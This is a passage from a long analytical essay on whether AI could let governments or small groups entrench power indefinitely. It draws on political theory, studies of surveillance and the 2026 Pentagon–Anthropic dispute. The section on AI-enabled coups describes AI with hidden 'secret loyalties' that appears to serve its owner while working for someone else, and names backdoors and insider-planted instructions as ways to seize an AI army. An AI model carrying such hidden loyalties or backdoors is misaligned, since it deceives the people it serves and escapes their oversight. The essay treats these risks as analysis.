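| 20% | halves each time | 65% | 65% |

If a government's risk of falling starts at 5% and halves each period, the risks are 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% and so on. Together they never exceed 10%, so the government has about a 90% chance of never falling. If the risk stays the same each period, the government will eventually fall, even if that risk is very small.

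Even the rows with a constant risk per period assume that the leaders halve their yearly risk every time the period doubles. A 5% risk over the first 10 years is about 0.5% a year. Over the seventeenth period, which lasts 655,360 years, it is about 8 in 100 million a year. If the yearly risk stayed at 0.5%, the leaders would last 200 years on average.

They might manage this because they could build stability gradually, improving their AI as they went and deciding later which values to fix, as Finnveden and colleagues point out. In Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia*, MacAskill notes that a group might at first only secure its hold on office, then begin to fix particular laws or values without a long-term plan. Entrenchment could become irreversible before anyone had the technology to rule indefinitely.

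But the leaders also have to avoid ruining themselves, and dictators have often made disastrous decisions. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, a theoretical paper on autocracy, argues that repression makes a dictator safer for now but gives him more to lose if he falls, so he chooses subordinates for loyalty over competence. This makes bad decisions more likely, and bad decisions and repression reinforce each other. The paper's examples include Hitler's attack on the Soviet Union and Saddam Hussein's invasion of Kuwait.

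AI could be both loyal and competent, which would remove the trade-off between the two. MacAskill also expects very capable AI to forecast events so well that leaders would rarely lose power by mistake. That is plausible if they listen, but a dictator can ignore good advice or train the AI to flatter him. He could also make a mistake when setting the AI's goals, and error correction would then preserve that mistake.

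The risk couldn't keep halving for ever anyway. Hanson expects that even a power that dominated Earth would face competition from alien civilisations in roughly a billion years. Finnveden and colleagues also think first contact is probably billions of years away. Alien competition is therefore a good objection to the last column of the table, but it makes almost no difference over a million years.

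### Does it take a hegemon?

Finnveden and colleagues build their main argument around a single dominant power. Hanson doubts that one will emerge, because he is sceptical that one AI project could suddenly pull far ahead of everyone else. He finds it easier to imagine many immortal powers competing. Competition might eventually make values stable, but the values that lasted would be the ones that won, and today's governments would lose if they didn't adopt them.

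Karnofsky takes this possibility seriously. In a world of competing digital societies, the most ambitious and aggressive might come to fill most of the galaxy while doing little except gather resources. He says he is far from confident in his own argument for lock-in and calls it one of the less developed parts of his work. But he sees several ways for military competition to end:

- The first country to develop advanced AI might gain the equivalent of centuries of technological progress over its rivals and take control.
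- The major powers might divide up space and agree not to attack one another.
- Defence might become so much easier than attack that nobody could take territory from anyone else.

In Econlib (2008), Caplan gives a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand. 80,000 Hours quotes him as lowering this to 0.1% if the number of independent countries doesn't fall, and raising it to 25% if only one remains. The number of countries affects his estimate this much at least partly because a world government could hardly exist alongside two hundred independent countries. His estimates are therefore little help in judging whether one of those countries could entrench its own regime.

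MacAskill thinks AI could remove the causes that ended past governments. A country could build an AGI-based institution within its own borders, and that institution could last indefinitely if the country kept a stable share of world power. Two countries could also sign a treaty and have all their police and military AI enforce it, if each could inspect the other's systems well enough to trust them.

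A state that relied on defence would need a lasting advantage over attackers. Castles and trenches once favoured defenders, but attackers eventually found ways past both. MacAskill thinks the advantage might become permanent in space if star systems are much easier to defend than to attack. Whoever settled them first could then keep them indefinitely, so the division of power when settlement began would matter enormously.

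Strong defence also wouldn't keep out foreign ideas. The Soviet Union had a powerful army, but on Caplan's account its officials lost faith when they compared their lives with those of people abroad. Loyal AI might be able to learn everything about a richer neighbour and still enforce the old constitution, provided that what it learned didn't change its goals.

Having a hegemon makes the biggest difference to the risk of value drift. A hegemon that feared drift could stop technological change and let its AI systems learn very little. A country with rivals couldn't safely do so unless its defences would hold against weapons centuries more advanced than its own. Otherwise, it would have to keep learning to keep up with its rivals and accept whatever risk of drift came with that.

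P1 is therefore plausible without a hegemon. A government with loyal AI, reliable checks on drift and defences that held for a thousand years would satisfy it. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, the government would need defences that could withstand everything its rivals invented in that time, unless those rivals had also agreed never to attack and had built AI to make sure they kept the agreement.

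## Why rulers need their people, and what AI changes

Many past governments fell because people they depended on turned against them. Generals changed sides, soldiers refused to shoot and workers went on strike. AI could protect a government by watching these people more closely, and by doing their work so that the government no longer needed them. Replacing people would change politics far more than watching them would, but nearly all the evidence so far is about surveillance.

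### What people can withhold

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that states serve their people partly because they can't run without them. A government needs taxes, and in most countries people's work produces most of what the government can tax. It needs clerks, police officers and soldiers. It also needs most people to obey the law without force, because no state has the resources to compel everyone all the time. People can therefore put pressure on a government by withholding their taxes, work or obedience.

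Rulers' need for soldiers protects people in two ways. A government that badly harms its troops' families risks having those troops mutiny or stand aside while someone else overthrows it. Individual soldiers and officials can also refuse orders they think are wrong. States have also built schools and extended political rights because they wanted skilled workers and motivated armies. Kulveit and colleagues think this helped turn South Korea and Taiwan from autocracies into democracies within about two generations.

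They suspect that this kind of pressure matters more than elections do, though it is hard to be sure because no state has ever been free of it. Depending on people stops a government from destroying its whole workforce, but it doesn't make the government good. Stalin needed workers and soldiers, and he still killed millions of people.

### Selectorate theory

A ruler rarely needs everyone's support. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2020) examines whose support a leader needs and how that affects policy. Its approach, called selectorate theory, uses two numbers. The selectorate, *S*, is the number of people who have an institutional say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition, *W*, is the smallest number of people whose support the leader needs to stay in power. *W* may be about half of the voters in a democracy,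 or a few hundred generals, police chiefs and party bosses in a dictatorship.

In a simple version of the theory, a leader has revenue *R* to spend. A challenger offers to share all of it among a new coalition of the same size, so each member would get *R*/*W*. But if the challenger chooses the members at random from the selectorate, a supporter who defects has only a *W*/*S* chance of a place, so defecting is worth (*W*/*S*) × (*R*/*W*) = *R*/*S* on average. The leader therefore has to pay each supporter slightly more than *R*/*S*, and can keep almost *R*(1 − *W*/*S*).

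The table shows what this means for three imaginary states, each with $10 billion to spend.

| State | Selectorate | Winning coalition | Payment to each supporter | Share the leader keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monarchy run by nobles | 2,000 | 1,000 | $5 million | 50% |
| One-party state | 1 million | 1,000 | $10,000 | 99.9% |
| Democracy | 10 million | 5 million | $1,000 | 50% |

The one-party leader has the strongest position because he can easily replace his supporters. Only aristocrats could hold senior posts under the tsars, but Stalin could promote almost anyone, including Nikita Khrushchev, who came from a peasant family. Stalin's subordinates knew he could easily replace them, so they were very submissive. The democratic leader has to please so many people that dividing the $5 billion among them gives each only $1,000. Spending it on roads and hospitals might be worth more to each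 of them, so leaders with large coalitions have a reason to govern well.

Other political scientists reanalysed the data behind this theory, controlling for how democratic each country was, and found that coalition size often failed to predict policy or predicted the opposite of what the theory implied. The theory's creators accepted that one of their statistical techniques was faulty, but ran new tests and stood by their conclusion. Critics also point out that many generals and officials have power they would keep if the leader fell. The theory is still useful for thinking about AI because it distinguishes the number of people a ruler needs from the number he rules.

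AI that could do the work of generals and police chiefs would reduce *W*. Suppose the one-party leader's coalition shrinks from 1,000 people to ten. Only ten people can now betray him, which matters more to him than the money he saves. The savings are less than $10 million, and he already kept 99.9% of the budget.

The simple model also takes revenue as given, but people have to produce it. A ruler who taxes farmers until they starve will have less to distribute next year, so even a ruler with a tiny coalition has some reason to keep the population alive and working. AI could remove that reason too if it produced the revenue instead.

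### The narrow corridor

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson think that free societies exist in a "narrow corridor" where the state and society as a whole balance each other's power. If the state becomes too strong for society to restrain, it becomes what they call a despotic Leviathan. Under an absent Leviathan, a state too weak to enforce the law, people are at the mercy of whoever is strongest locally.

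Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, argue that AGI could push a society out of the corridor on either side. A government could use it for surveillance and control on an unprecedented scale, or private groups could gain so much power from AGI that the state could no longer govern them. A government that is slow to adopt AI isn't necessarily safer for its people, since a company or an armed group might take its place.

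Bullock and colleagues also consider how automation would change government offices. Officials now have a good deal of discretion, so someone who handles benefit claims might overlook a form that arrives a day late. An AI system could apply the rule to everyone in the same way, which would be fairer in some respects and leave less room for bribes. But officials can also use their discretion to obstruct harmful orders, for example by deliberately losing a list of dissidents. Removing discretion makes a government better at carrying out its decisions, whether or not they are good.

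### How automation weakens people's leverage

Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose their leverage without anyone planning it, a process they call gradual disempowerment. Businesses replace workers with AI because it is cheaper, and governments replace officials with it because it is faster. Each decision may be sensible, but together they leave a state that hardly needs its people.

Taxes are the clearest example of how rulers depend on their people. Wages have made up about 60% of US output for over a century. Imagine an economy that produces 100 units a year, of which workers earn 60, and a government that taxes all income at 30%. Workers then pay 18 of the 30 units the government collects. Suppose AI raises output to 500 while total wages stay at 60. Workers still pay 18 units, but the government now collects 150, so their share of its revenue falls from 60% to 12%. The government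 could afford to be very generous, but if everyone stopped work in protest, it would lose a much smaller share of its income than before.

AI would weaken people's influence over the security forces as well. Soldiers may refuse to attack a crowd that includes their families, or refuse an order on moral grounds, but a drone won't unless someone builds it to. In the courts, AI might draft and interpret laws so complicated that people would need more AI to use them.

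A government could even change what people want. *Polarization by Design* (2025) models elites who can pay to shift public opinion. In the model, elites shift opinion further and faster when AI makes persuasion cheaper, and societies with a single elite move towards polarisation faster. The result is theoretical, and real people may learn to distrust AI propaganda. But if cheap persuasion works, a government could reduce disobedience without force.

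Governments would have strong reasons to automate even if they didn't want to entrench themselves. A country that kept human soldiers and planners might fall behind rivals that didn't. AI officials would also be less likely to take bribes or build their own power bases. Kulveit and colleagues expect the early results to look good, with less crime and better public services, which would make it harder to persuade anyone to stop.

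Voters could object while they still have leverage, and some democracies might keep people in the army and the courts. Kulveit and colleagues reply that companies profiting from automation would use their growing wealth to influence politicians and public opinion. That prediction is plausible, but the process it describes has barely begun.

They may also underestimate how much formal rules could still achieve. Elections bind a government only if someone enforces the result, which now depends on soldiers and officials refusing to serve a loser who stays in office. AI systems built to obey the constitution could enforce the result too. Citizens would then keep their power even if the government didn't need their work, as long as nobody could make the AI obey someone else instead.

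### A workforce loyal to one leader

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) worry in *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI might obey one person. Even dictators now depend on soldiers, civil servants and a large workforce, which spreads power through society. A leader could replace these people with AI systems loyal only to that leader. Competition with other countries might lead an army to adopt such systems before anyone has checked them properly.

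The leader could start with the civil service instead of the army. Loyal AI there could watch opponents, censor criticism and produce propaganda, letting him gain power gradually while lawfully holding office.

After a successful coup, the leader could also replace the people who had helped him with AI. Past rulers had to keep rewarding such supporters, who could otherwise remove them as they had removed the last ruler. In selectorate theory's terms, the winning coalition (*W*) could shrink to one person. The few people deciding whether to help with such a coup would have good reason to refuse, because the leader would no longer need them once it succeeded.

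A ruler with an AI army would still have to trust whoever built it. Davidson and colleagues describe AI with secret loyalties, which appears to serve its owner or the law but works for someone else. A company's chief executive could have AI build this loyalty into the next generation of systems, which could pass it on to their successors. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists other ways to take over an AI army, including backdoors, instructions planted by insiders and cyberattacks. If a dictator replaced a thousand officers with AI, twenty engineers might then be able to overthrow him. Until he had AI that could maintain and check itself, he would still need a winning coalition, though a smaller one with different members.

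### What oil states suggest

Some governments already get much of their income from sources other than their people's work, mostly oil. Political scientists call them rentier states. Kulveit and colleagues use them to illustrate what AI might do. People who pay little tax tend to take less part in politics, and the government can use its oil money to keep the army and leading families loyal.

*Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a "token tax" on AI, makes the same comparison. It urges governments to pass such taxes early, while they still have reasons to care about citizens' needs. But it overstates the harm by claiming that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Most Saudi citizens live comfortably by world standards, and many have government jobs, but they lack political power. A government that doesn't need its people may still treat them well, though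 they can do little if it stops.

It is also hard to tell how much oil is to blame. Saudi Arabia was an absolute monarchy before anyone found oil there. Norway was already a stable democracy when companies discovered oil off its coast in 1969. Its voters have kept replacing governments since then, and the state has saved much of the oil money in a public fund. So democracy can survive great wealth that doesn't come from citizens' work, at least where strong institutions come first. This is encouraging for countries that are democracies when AGI arrives.

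Norway is a limited test, though, because its government still needs Norwegians. They pay high taxes, do most of the country's work and serve in its army. A prime minister who cancelled an election could expect strikes and disobedient police.

Even an autocrat with plenty of oil can depend on his people. In 1978, strikes by Iranian oil workers cut off much of the Shah's income, and his government fell a few months later when the army declared itself neutral. Oil revenue meant he needed little from taxpayers, but he still needed workers to pump the oil and soldiers to defend him. AI that could do both jobs would reduce a ruler's dependence on his people much more than oil does.

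### Facial recognition and unrest in China

The best-known study of whether AI strengthens an autocracy is about an older and much narrower technology, facial recognition in China during the 2010s. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) searched 2,997,105 government contracts and found 28,023 in which police and other security agencies bought from facial-recognition companies. They compared these purchases with 9,267 protests, public demands and threats that the news media reported between 2014 and 2020.

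When unrest in a prefecture, a unit of local government, was one standard deviation higher, its security agencies bought about 0.2 standard deviations more facial recognition in the next quarter. That is roughly 0.7 extra contracts for every 18 extra events. The increase came mostly after the unrest, which suggests that the agencies were responding to it.

It is harder to tell whether the AI then reduced unrest. Police buy more of it where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison might make AI appear to cause protests. Beraja and colleagues avoided this problem by using the weather, which police purchases don't affect. Thunder, for example, affects whether people protest on a day when there is unrest elsewhere in the country. The researchers combined 18 weather measures to predict when each prefecture would have more unrest, then checked whether AI weakened the connection between weather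 and unrest.

Protest-friendly weather raised unrest less in prefectures with more police AI. A one standard deviation increase in such weather raised unrest by about 0.92 standard deviations in a prefecture with an average stock of police AI, and by about 0.69, a quarter less, where the stock was one standard deviation above average. Facial recognition combined with high-resolution cameras had a larger effect, but cameras alone had none. AI bought by schools, hospitals and other bodies outside the security services didn't reduce unrest, so the result doesn't just reflect well-run places buying more technology.

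The estimate is not very precise. In two of the four versions of the analysis, it is significant only at the 10% level rather than the usual 5%. Censorship could also distort the count, because officials who bought AI might have become better at hiding protests as well as preventing them. Beraja and colleagues found similar results for more and less sensitive kinds of unrest, which makes such distortion less likely but doesn't rule it out.

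The purchases also helped the companies selling the technology. Within two years of winning a security contract in a prefecture with recent unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products, an increase of nearly half. Many were for commercial customers, and the company became about three times as likely to start exporting. Spending on repression therefore funded innovation, some of which could be used for further repression.

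These findings fall far short of establishing P1. Suppose a regime has a 4% chance of falling each year, and popular unrest accounts for a quarter of that risk. Even if facial recognition cut the risk from unrest by a quarter, the total annual risk would still be 3.75%, more than fifty times the level at which a regime has even odds of lasting a thousand years. Beraja and colleagues themselves say that China's stability doesn't rest mainly on AI.

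### What later work found

Minxin Pei, who has written a book on Chinese surveillance, thinks it depends mainly on people and organisation. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Minxin Pei* (2024), he estimates that between 9.8 and 15.4 million people act as general informants, mostly without pay. Around politically sensitive dates, local authorities may assign five people to watch one target. Cameras have blind spots, and people can evade tracking by wearing a mask or leaving their phone at home.

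Pei also thinks the system works well only because it has few people to watch. Its two main blacklists cover slightly under 1% of the population, and he thinks protests by another 1% could overwhelm it. Even so, he thinks only insiders plausibly threaten Xi Jinping's rule. If he is right, technology that controls crowds does little about the greatest threat to the ruler, but replacing insiders with AI would remove it.

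Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* that recorded dissent in China kept rising as surveillance expanded. This doesn't contradict Beraja and colleagues, because there might have been even more protests without AI.

Recorded protests in China have fallen, but censorship makes it hard to tell whether the government has become better at preventing dissent or only at hiding it. Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor 2026* (2026) counted 846 protests between April and June, 45% fewer than in the same months of 2025. It attributes much of the fall to a censorship campaign that began in February, after which protest posts on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, fell by about half. Wage protests had been increasing until then, and Freedom House recorded 60% more of them in the four months before the 2026 Lunar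 New Year than a year earlier.

In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) identify a problem that more data may not solve. Any system that predicts who is dangerous needs a threshold for flagging someone. If the threshold is low, the police harass many innocent people, who may turn against the government, but if it is high, the police miss real opponents.

The problem is severe because real threats are rare. In a hypothetical city of a million adults, 100 are planning a revolt. A system with a low threshold catches 90 of them but also flags 1% of everyone else, which is about 10,000 innocent people. Raising the threshold cuts the number of innocent people flagged to 100, but the system then catches only 40 plotters.

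Anastasopoulos and Lian think this leads governments to tighten control until people object, then suddenly relax it. Their main example is China's zero-covid policy, which officials enforced rigidly for nearly three years. After protests spread across the country in November 2022, the government abandoned most restrictions on 7 December. The example shows how overreach can provoke a backlash, but it is weak evidence about AI because people were mainly protesting against lockdowns, not a computer's mistakes.

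Better AI could also make the choice of threshold easier. A government with enough AI could quietly investigate all 10,000 people and leave the innocent ones alone. And a government that didn't need its people's work or obedience would have less to fear from their anger. So the dilemma may not always constrain autocrats as seriously as it does now.

### Six systems in six countries

Democracies have these tools too. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six AI systems from countries with different kinds of government. They used public sources to trace each system through ten stages, from idea to current use, looking for features that could support authoritarian practices.

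| System | Use | Finding of Sania and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety (United States) | Reads vehicle number plates | Police often give vague reasons for searches, which makes audits ineffective |
| Facial recognition vans (Britain) | Look for suspects in public places | Police have wide discretion and little specific regulation |
| SlimmeCheck (Amsterdam) | Looked for welfare fraud | It wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often |
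| Lavender (Israel) | Identified military targets in Gaza | Analysts reportedly spent only 20 seconds checking a target |
| IJOP (Xinjiang, China) | Combines data on Uyghurs for the police | Simple rules decide whom to detain, despite the advanced surveillance |
| Sfera (Moscow) | Takes metro payments by facial recognition | By 2022, it had led to the detention of 141 people for protesting |

Sania and colleagues found that AI systems in both democracies and autocracies had features that could support repression. Centralised systems such as Sfera could escape oversight because the security services controlled them. Flock Safety's network escaped it because so many police forces, businesses and residents' groups used the cameras that nobody was clearly responsible. Bernard (2026), in *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism*, sees some difference between regimes. Arrests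 before a protest and control of information appeared mainly in the Chinese and Russian systems, while the American and Israeli ones had safeguards that didn't work.

The comparison can't establish that democracies are as dangerous as autocracies. Sania and colleagues looked only for features that enable repression, left those that restrain it to later research, and chose systems with enough public information to study. Of the six systems, only SlimmeCheck has been formally shut down. Amsterdam officials ended it after audits found bias. This is a single case, but an entrenched government could avoid this kind of correction.

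The same tools are spreading to governments that could not have built them. Global Voices' *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship* (2026) cites research finding that 11 African governments have spent more than $2 billion on AI surveillance. Beraja finds in *Artificial Intelligence and Governments* that autocracies and weak democracies are more likely than other countries to buy AI from China.

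Pei doubts that such buyers will achieve China's level of control, because they can't import the Communist Party and its informants. Carrozza and colleagues think the tools may still make the most difference in these countries, since they let a government skip decades of building a surveillance state. Both could be right, because a country can gain much more control and still have less than China. Once a government has connected cameras to its identity records, the next government inherits the system.

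### AI in citizens' hands

AI can also strengthen people against their governments. Someone who doubts a minister's claim can ask AI to check it against the budget, the law and what the minister said last year. This used to take a journalist or a lawyer. Beraja and colleagues searched nearly three million contracts to find out what the Chinese police were buying, and a local newspaper could now do a similar search with AI. Citizens could use AI to translate appeals, draft complaints and find others with the same grievance.

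Much of this doesn't require the government's permission. The Human Rights Foundation's *AI for Individual Rights newsletter* welcomes new open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run privately. A dissident with such a model doesn't have to send questions to a company that might pass them to the police.

People can also fight surveillance in court. Indian police used vans with facial recognition to scan crowds at recent youth protests over leaked exam papers. HRF reports that activists are challenging this in two court cases. Carrozza and colleagues note that even in China, a post can spread widely before censors remove it, and people can infer from its removal that something important has happened.

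In a democracy, these benefits could outweigh the harm from better surveillance. But information gives people power only if they can act on it. A voter who learns that a minister is corrupt can help vote the minister out, and a soldier who learns that an order is illegal can refuse it. If AI has replaced the soldiers and no one counts the votes honestly, everyone could know exactly what the government was doing and still be unable to stop it. The government could also close its records, and it would probably have far more computing power than its critics.

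AI therefore helps citizens most where courts and elections still work, and while governments still need people. It might also help citizens preserve those conditions, for example by exposing an attempt to make the army's AI loyal to one person before the attempt succeeds.

### From watching people to replacing them

The studies of surveillance are about AI that assists governments still run by people, and many of the weaknesses they find come from relying on those people. Informants can't be everywhere, local officials manipulate their figures, and someone has to clean the cameras. Bullock and colleagues describe a tax department whose AI identified fake companies. Inspectors confirmed that the companies didn't exist, but the department acted slowly and inconsistently because it had no clear procedure. AGI could also do the work of the inspectors and officials, so the limits of today's surveillance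 are only weak evidence that AI couldn't entrench a government.

The successes are also weak evidence. Facial recognition that weakens the effect of protest-friendly weather by a quarter doesn't show that an AI army would obey its commander, or that a state could run without human workers. The closest evidence is Beraja and colleagues' data on police hiring. A year after police departments bought facial recognition, they were hiring fewer officers, and a larger share of those they hired worked at desks. AI had taken over some patrol work, but people still gave the orders and made the arrests.

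It would be more useful to know how much of a government's revenue comes from AI, whether its army could fight without willing soldiers, and how long essential services would last in a general strike. None of these studies measures such things.

People's leverage also may not decline steadily as AI takes over more of their work. Suppose AI does 95% of the jobs in an army, but nobody can replace the technicians who do the other 5%. The technicians could still stop the army by refusing to work, so a ruler would have to keep them loyal. If AI then learned to do their jobs too, that leverage would disappear at once. A government could therefore stop needing its people quite suddenly, and evidence from before the change would give little warning of it.

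## Which governments could be entrenched, and how likely it is

According to P2, some present governments are likely to use AI to make their power last. They would need both the desire and the means, and the means are very unevenly spread. 80,000 Hours notes that no country accounts for more than a quarter of world output and no company for even 1%. AI hardware is far more concentrated. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia took 83% of the AI chip market by value in early 2026, that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced semiconductors, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing power.

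### Four possible outcomes

The United States or China could become a hegemon. Its government would first have to control the leading AI project, either by owning it or by having a firm hold on the company that does. It would then need a lead too large for any rival to stop it, and it would have to act before others caught up. According to a Forethought note on AGI and world government, a country with such a lead might be able to automate more than 99% of its economy, quickly build an army, disarm other powers without bloodshed and prevent anyone else from building superintelligence. Other states might keep their own flags and parliaments, but the hegemon would set the terms. Power would belong to whoever the AI obeyed. In the United States, that might be the president alone, or the president within limits set by Congress and the courts.

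An alliance could gain the same lead together, but its members would have to agree before any of them was far enough ahead to manage alone. The governments on the project's board would hold power, and each could object if another became authoritarian. Forethought suggests giving each member a fixed share of the votes, roughly in proportion to its population when it joins. Otherwise a country could create millions of digital citizens and outvote everyone else. But fixed shares would entrench today's balance between the members, and could become very unfair as real populations changed. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, favours something of this kind. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* quotes him telling CBS that one government could abuse AI as easily as one company could, and that elected governments might oversee it jointly.

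A world government would make law for everyone, whereas a hegemon could leave other states to run their own affairs. Forethought describes how the first AGI project might become a world government without a founding treaty. The project has to decide whose instructions its AGI will follow, and the obvious choice is its own board. If AGI soon leads to superintelligence, the board can then decide what happens to the rest of the world, including whether to give any power back.

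States could also set up a world government by treaty, but Forethought doubts that the United States would give up so much power, or that a global democracy would be safe from authoritarians. It cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join a shared AGI project.

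In the fourth outcome, nobody gets far ahead, and many states use AI to secure themselves at home. Each country's current government could then stay in power. This requires much less from AI, because a government needs only AI that can replace its own police and soldiers, and enough deterrence to keep other states out. An agreement between the largest powers would make this outcome easier to reach. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes one such proposal, in which the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, calls for the United States and China to regulate AI jointly. The plan is meant to end a dangerous race, but it would probably also make each government less able to overthrow the other.

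Most of these states would have to rent their AI from abroad. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that the US Department of Commerce imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on 12 June 2026 and lifted them on 30 June. A foreign government that relied on either model would probably have been without it for 18 days. If its police and army had run on that model, it might have lost control of the country.

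### How a small lead could grow

Suppose a Chinese lab always reaches each level of AI three months after an American one. If AI makes research ten times faster, that three-month lag would equal two and a half years of progress at today's pace. If it makes research forty times faster, the lag would equal ten years, and China's weapons might be a generation behind America's.

A speed-up on this scale is plausible because AI's capacity for research is growing quickly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that worldwide research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while AI's total cognitive work grows more than 500 times faster than people's. Once AI does about as much research as people do, its growth will largely determine how fast total research effort grows.

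The three-month gap could also widen. The leader has better AI to do its research, so it improves its AI faster, which speeds up its research again. More computing power would also help. Forethought's newsletter, *ForeWord* (2026), estimates that the United States has about nine times China's AI computing power, though its research is only a few months ahead. Extra computing power doesn't speed up research in proportion, because some steps have to wait for others. *ForeWord* estimates that one leading American lab has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, and that this might make its research 1.9 times as fast, which is close to the square root of 3.5. At that rate, if the two labs started level, after a year the American lab would be ahead by almost a year of the Chinese lab's progress.

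A country might be able to make its lead permanent by controlling access to space. Another article in the newsletter considers whether the first country to industrialise space could shoot down its rivals' rockets as they took off. It estimates that the interceptors would cost $150 billion to $390 billion to set up, which the United States could afford. Rivals could respond by launching many rockets at once, attacking the interceptors or threatening war on Earth. The article gives about a 5% chance that an early lead in space would let a country dominate everyone else, and about an 85% chance that the lead would be large but rivals could still catch up.

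### What could stop the leader

Theft would be the fastest way to catch up, since anyone who copied a trained model would get years of work at once. Forethought's newsletter says that AI companies are not on course to protect themselves against a determined state. Zvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* quotes Christiano, an AI safety researcher, as saying that if a company built very powerful AI and held it back for safety, there is a good chance that someone would steal it or that it would leak. But a thief would still need chips to run the model, and if China stole the best American model tomorrow, the United States could run about nine times as many copies of it.

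Rivals could also catch up legally by reading published research or downloading open models. In *Locked Down*, the policy writer Leicht expects today's most dangerous AI abilities to reach consumer hardware eventually unless governments intervene, which he thinks they could do successfully. A government with the best AI and control over chips could use its AI to find and block anyone who was catching up, whereas early modern rulers couldn't use a printing press to stop other people from printing.

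Other countries could threaten war, or refuse to supply parts for making chips, unless the leading country shared its model. According to Forethought's note, such threats might preserve the balance of power. They would work less well against an alliance that included the whole chip supply chain. They also depend on rivals noticing the danger in time, which would be hard if the decisive progress took only weeks.

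Chips and energy limit what every country can do with AI, and chip factories and power stations take years to build. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* expects much less acceleration in fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments than in mathematics or computer science. The leading country in AI might therefore design new weapons long before it could build them. This would help the country that could build fastest, which might be China even if the United States had better models.

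### The chance that a few people take control

The most detailed estimate is in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, a post for Forethought's newsletter by the pseudonymous writer nonplus (2026). It gives about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that people solve the alignment problem. For example, if superintelligence is 70% likely to arrive this century, and people are 50% likely to solve alignment if it does, the chance of all three happening is about 8%.

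nonplus attributes more than half of the 23% to routes that include a head of government. In one of the two largest, an autocracy gets ahead of the democracies in AI. In the other, the elected leader of a democracy joins forces with a top AI company, which would entrench an office-holder by ending the regime that put that person in office. Routes that involve only the leaders of AI companies add up to about 8%, mainly because a company has to get past its own government. That leaves about 15% for everything else, so the share involving a head of government is between 11.5% and 15%.

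These figures are rough estimates with wide ranges, and nonplus produced them by combining gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. A model like this can expose inconsistent guesses, but it adds no evidence. Small errors in the inputs can also multiply, and hardly anyone can tell a 50% chance from a 60% one when the event has never happened before. If a route to power has four steps and each has a 50% chance, the whole route has a chance of about 6%. At 60% a step, the chance is about 13%.

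Whether an autocracy will overtake the democracies is very uncertain. China has a ninth of America's AI computing power, so it would struggle to take the lead soon unless it stole American models, the United States slowed down, or China built factories and robots much faster. But the estimate covers the rest of the century, and nobody can forecast computing power that far ahead.

Forethought's note on world government agrees that a company is the least likely to end up in charge, because governments have far more force, can monitor companies, and can take them over if they become too powerful. It gives no overall probability, because so much depends on how fast AI improves, how long that improvement lasts, and how many projects share in it. It treats the choice of who builds AGI first as still open, and leans towards a coalition of democracies.

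Caplan's 5% for a lasting world totalitarian government is lower, but he didn't assume that anyone would build superintelligence.

None of these numbers measures P2. The 23% excludes cases where a ruling party of several thousand people keeps power forever, or where ninety autocracies each secure themselves at home. It also includes takeovers by company leaders, which would remove an existing government instead of entrenching it. On the same assumptions about AI, the chance that at least one existing government entrenches itself within its own borders is probably well above 15%.

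### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The low estimate for companies assumes that governments can control them, and a dispute in 2026 tested this. In July 2025 Anthropic and three other companies had signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with the US Department of Defense, now also known as the Department of War. Anthropic wanted to rule out using its AI, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. It argued that such surveillance violates fundamental rights and that today's models aren't reliable enough to control the weapons.

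In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which takes these dates from the later court opinion. The next day, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude, and Hegseth ordered military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label* reports. On 3 March, Hegseth formally declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. The acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, later said that control of the military belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company", according to CGTN (2026).

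Anthropic sued over both designations. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked one in March, calling the department's conduct "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. Anthropic won that case in August, though Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one.

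The courts disagreed partly because the laws differ. The law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the San Francisco court read the first law as requiring a bad motive and found that Anthropic had none. The majority in Washington held that the second law requires only a reasonable fear of risk. The department's evidence was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms of use. The dissenting judge thought the second law, like the first, required a bad motive.

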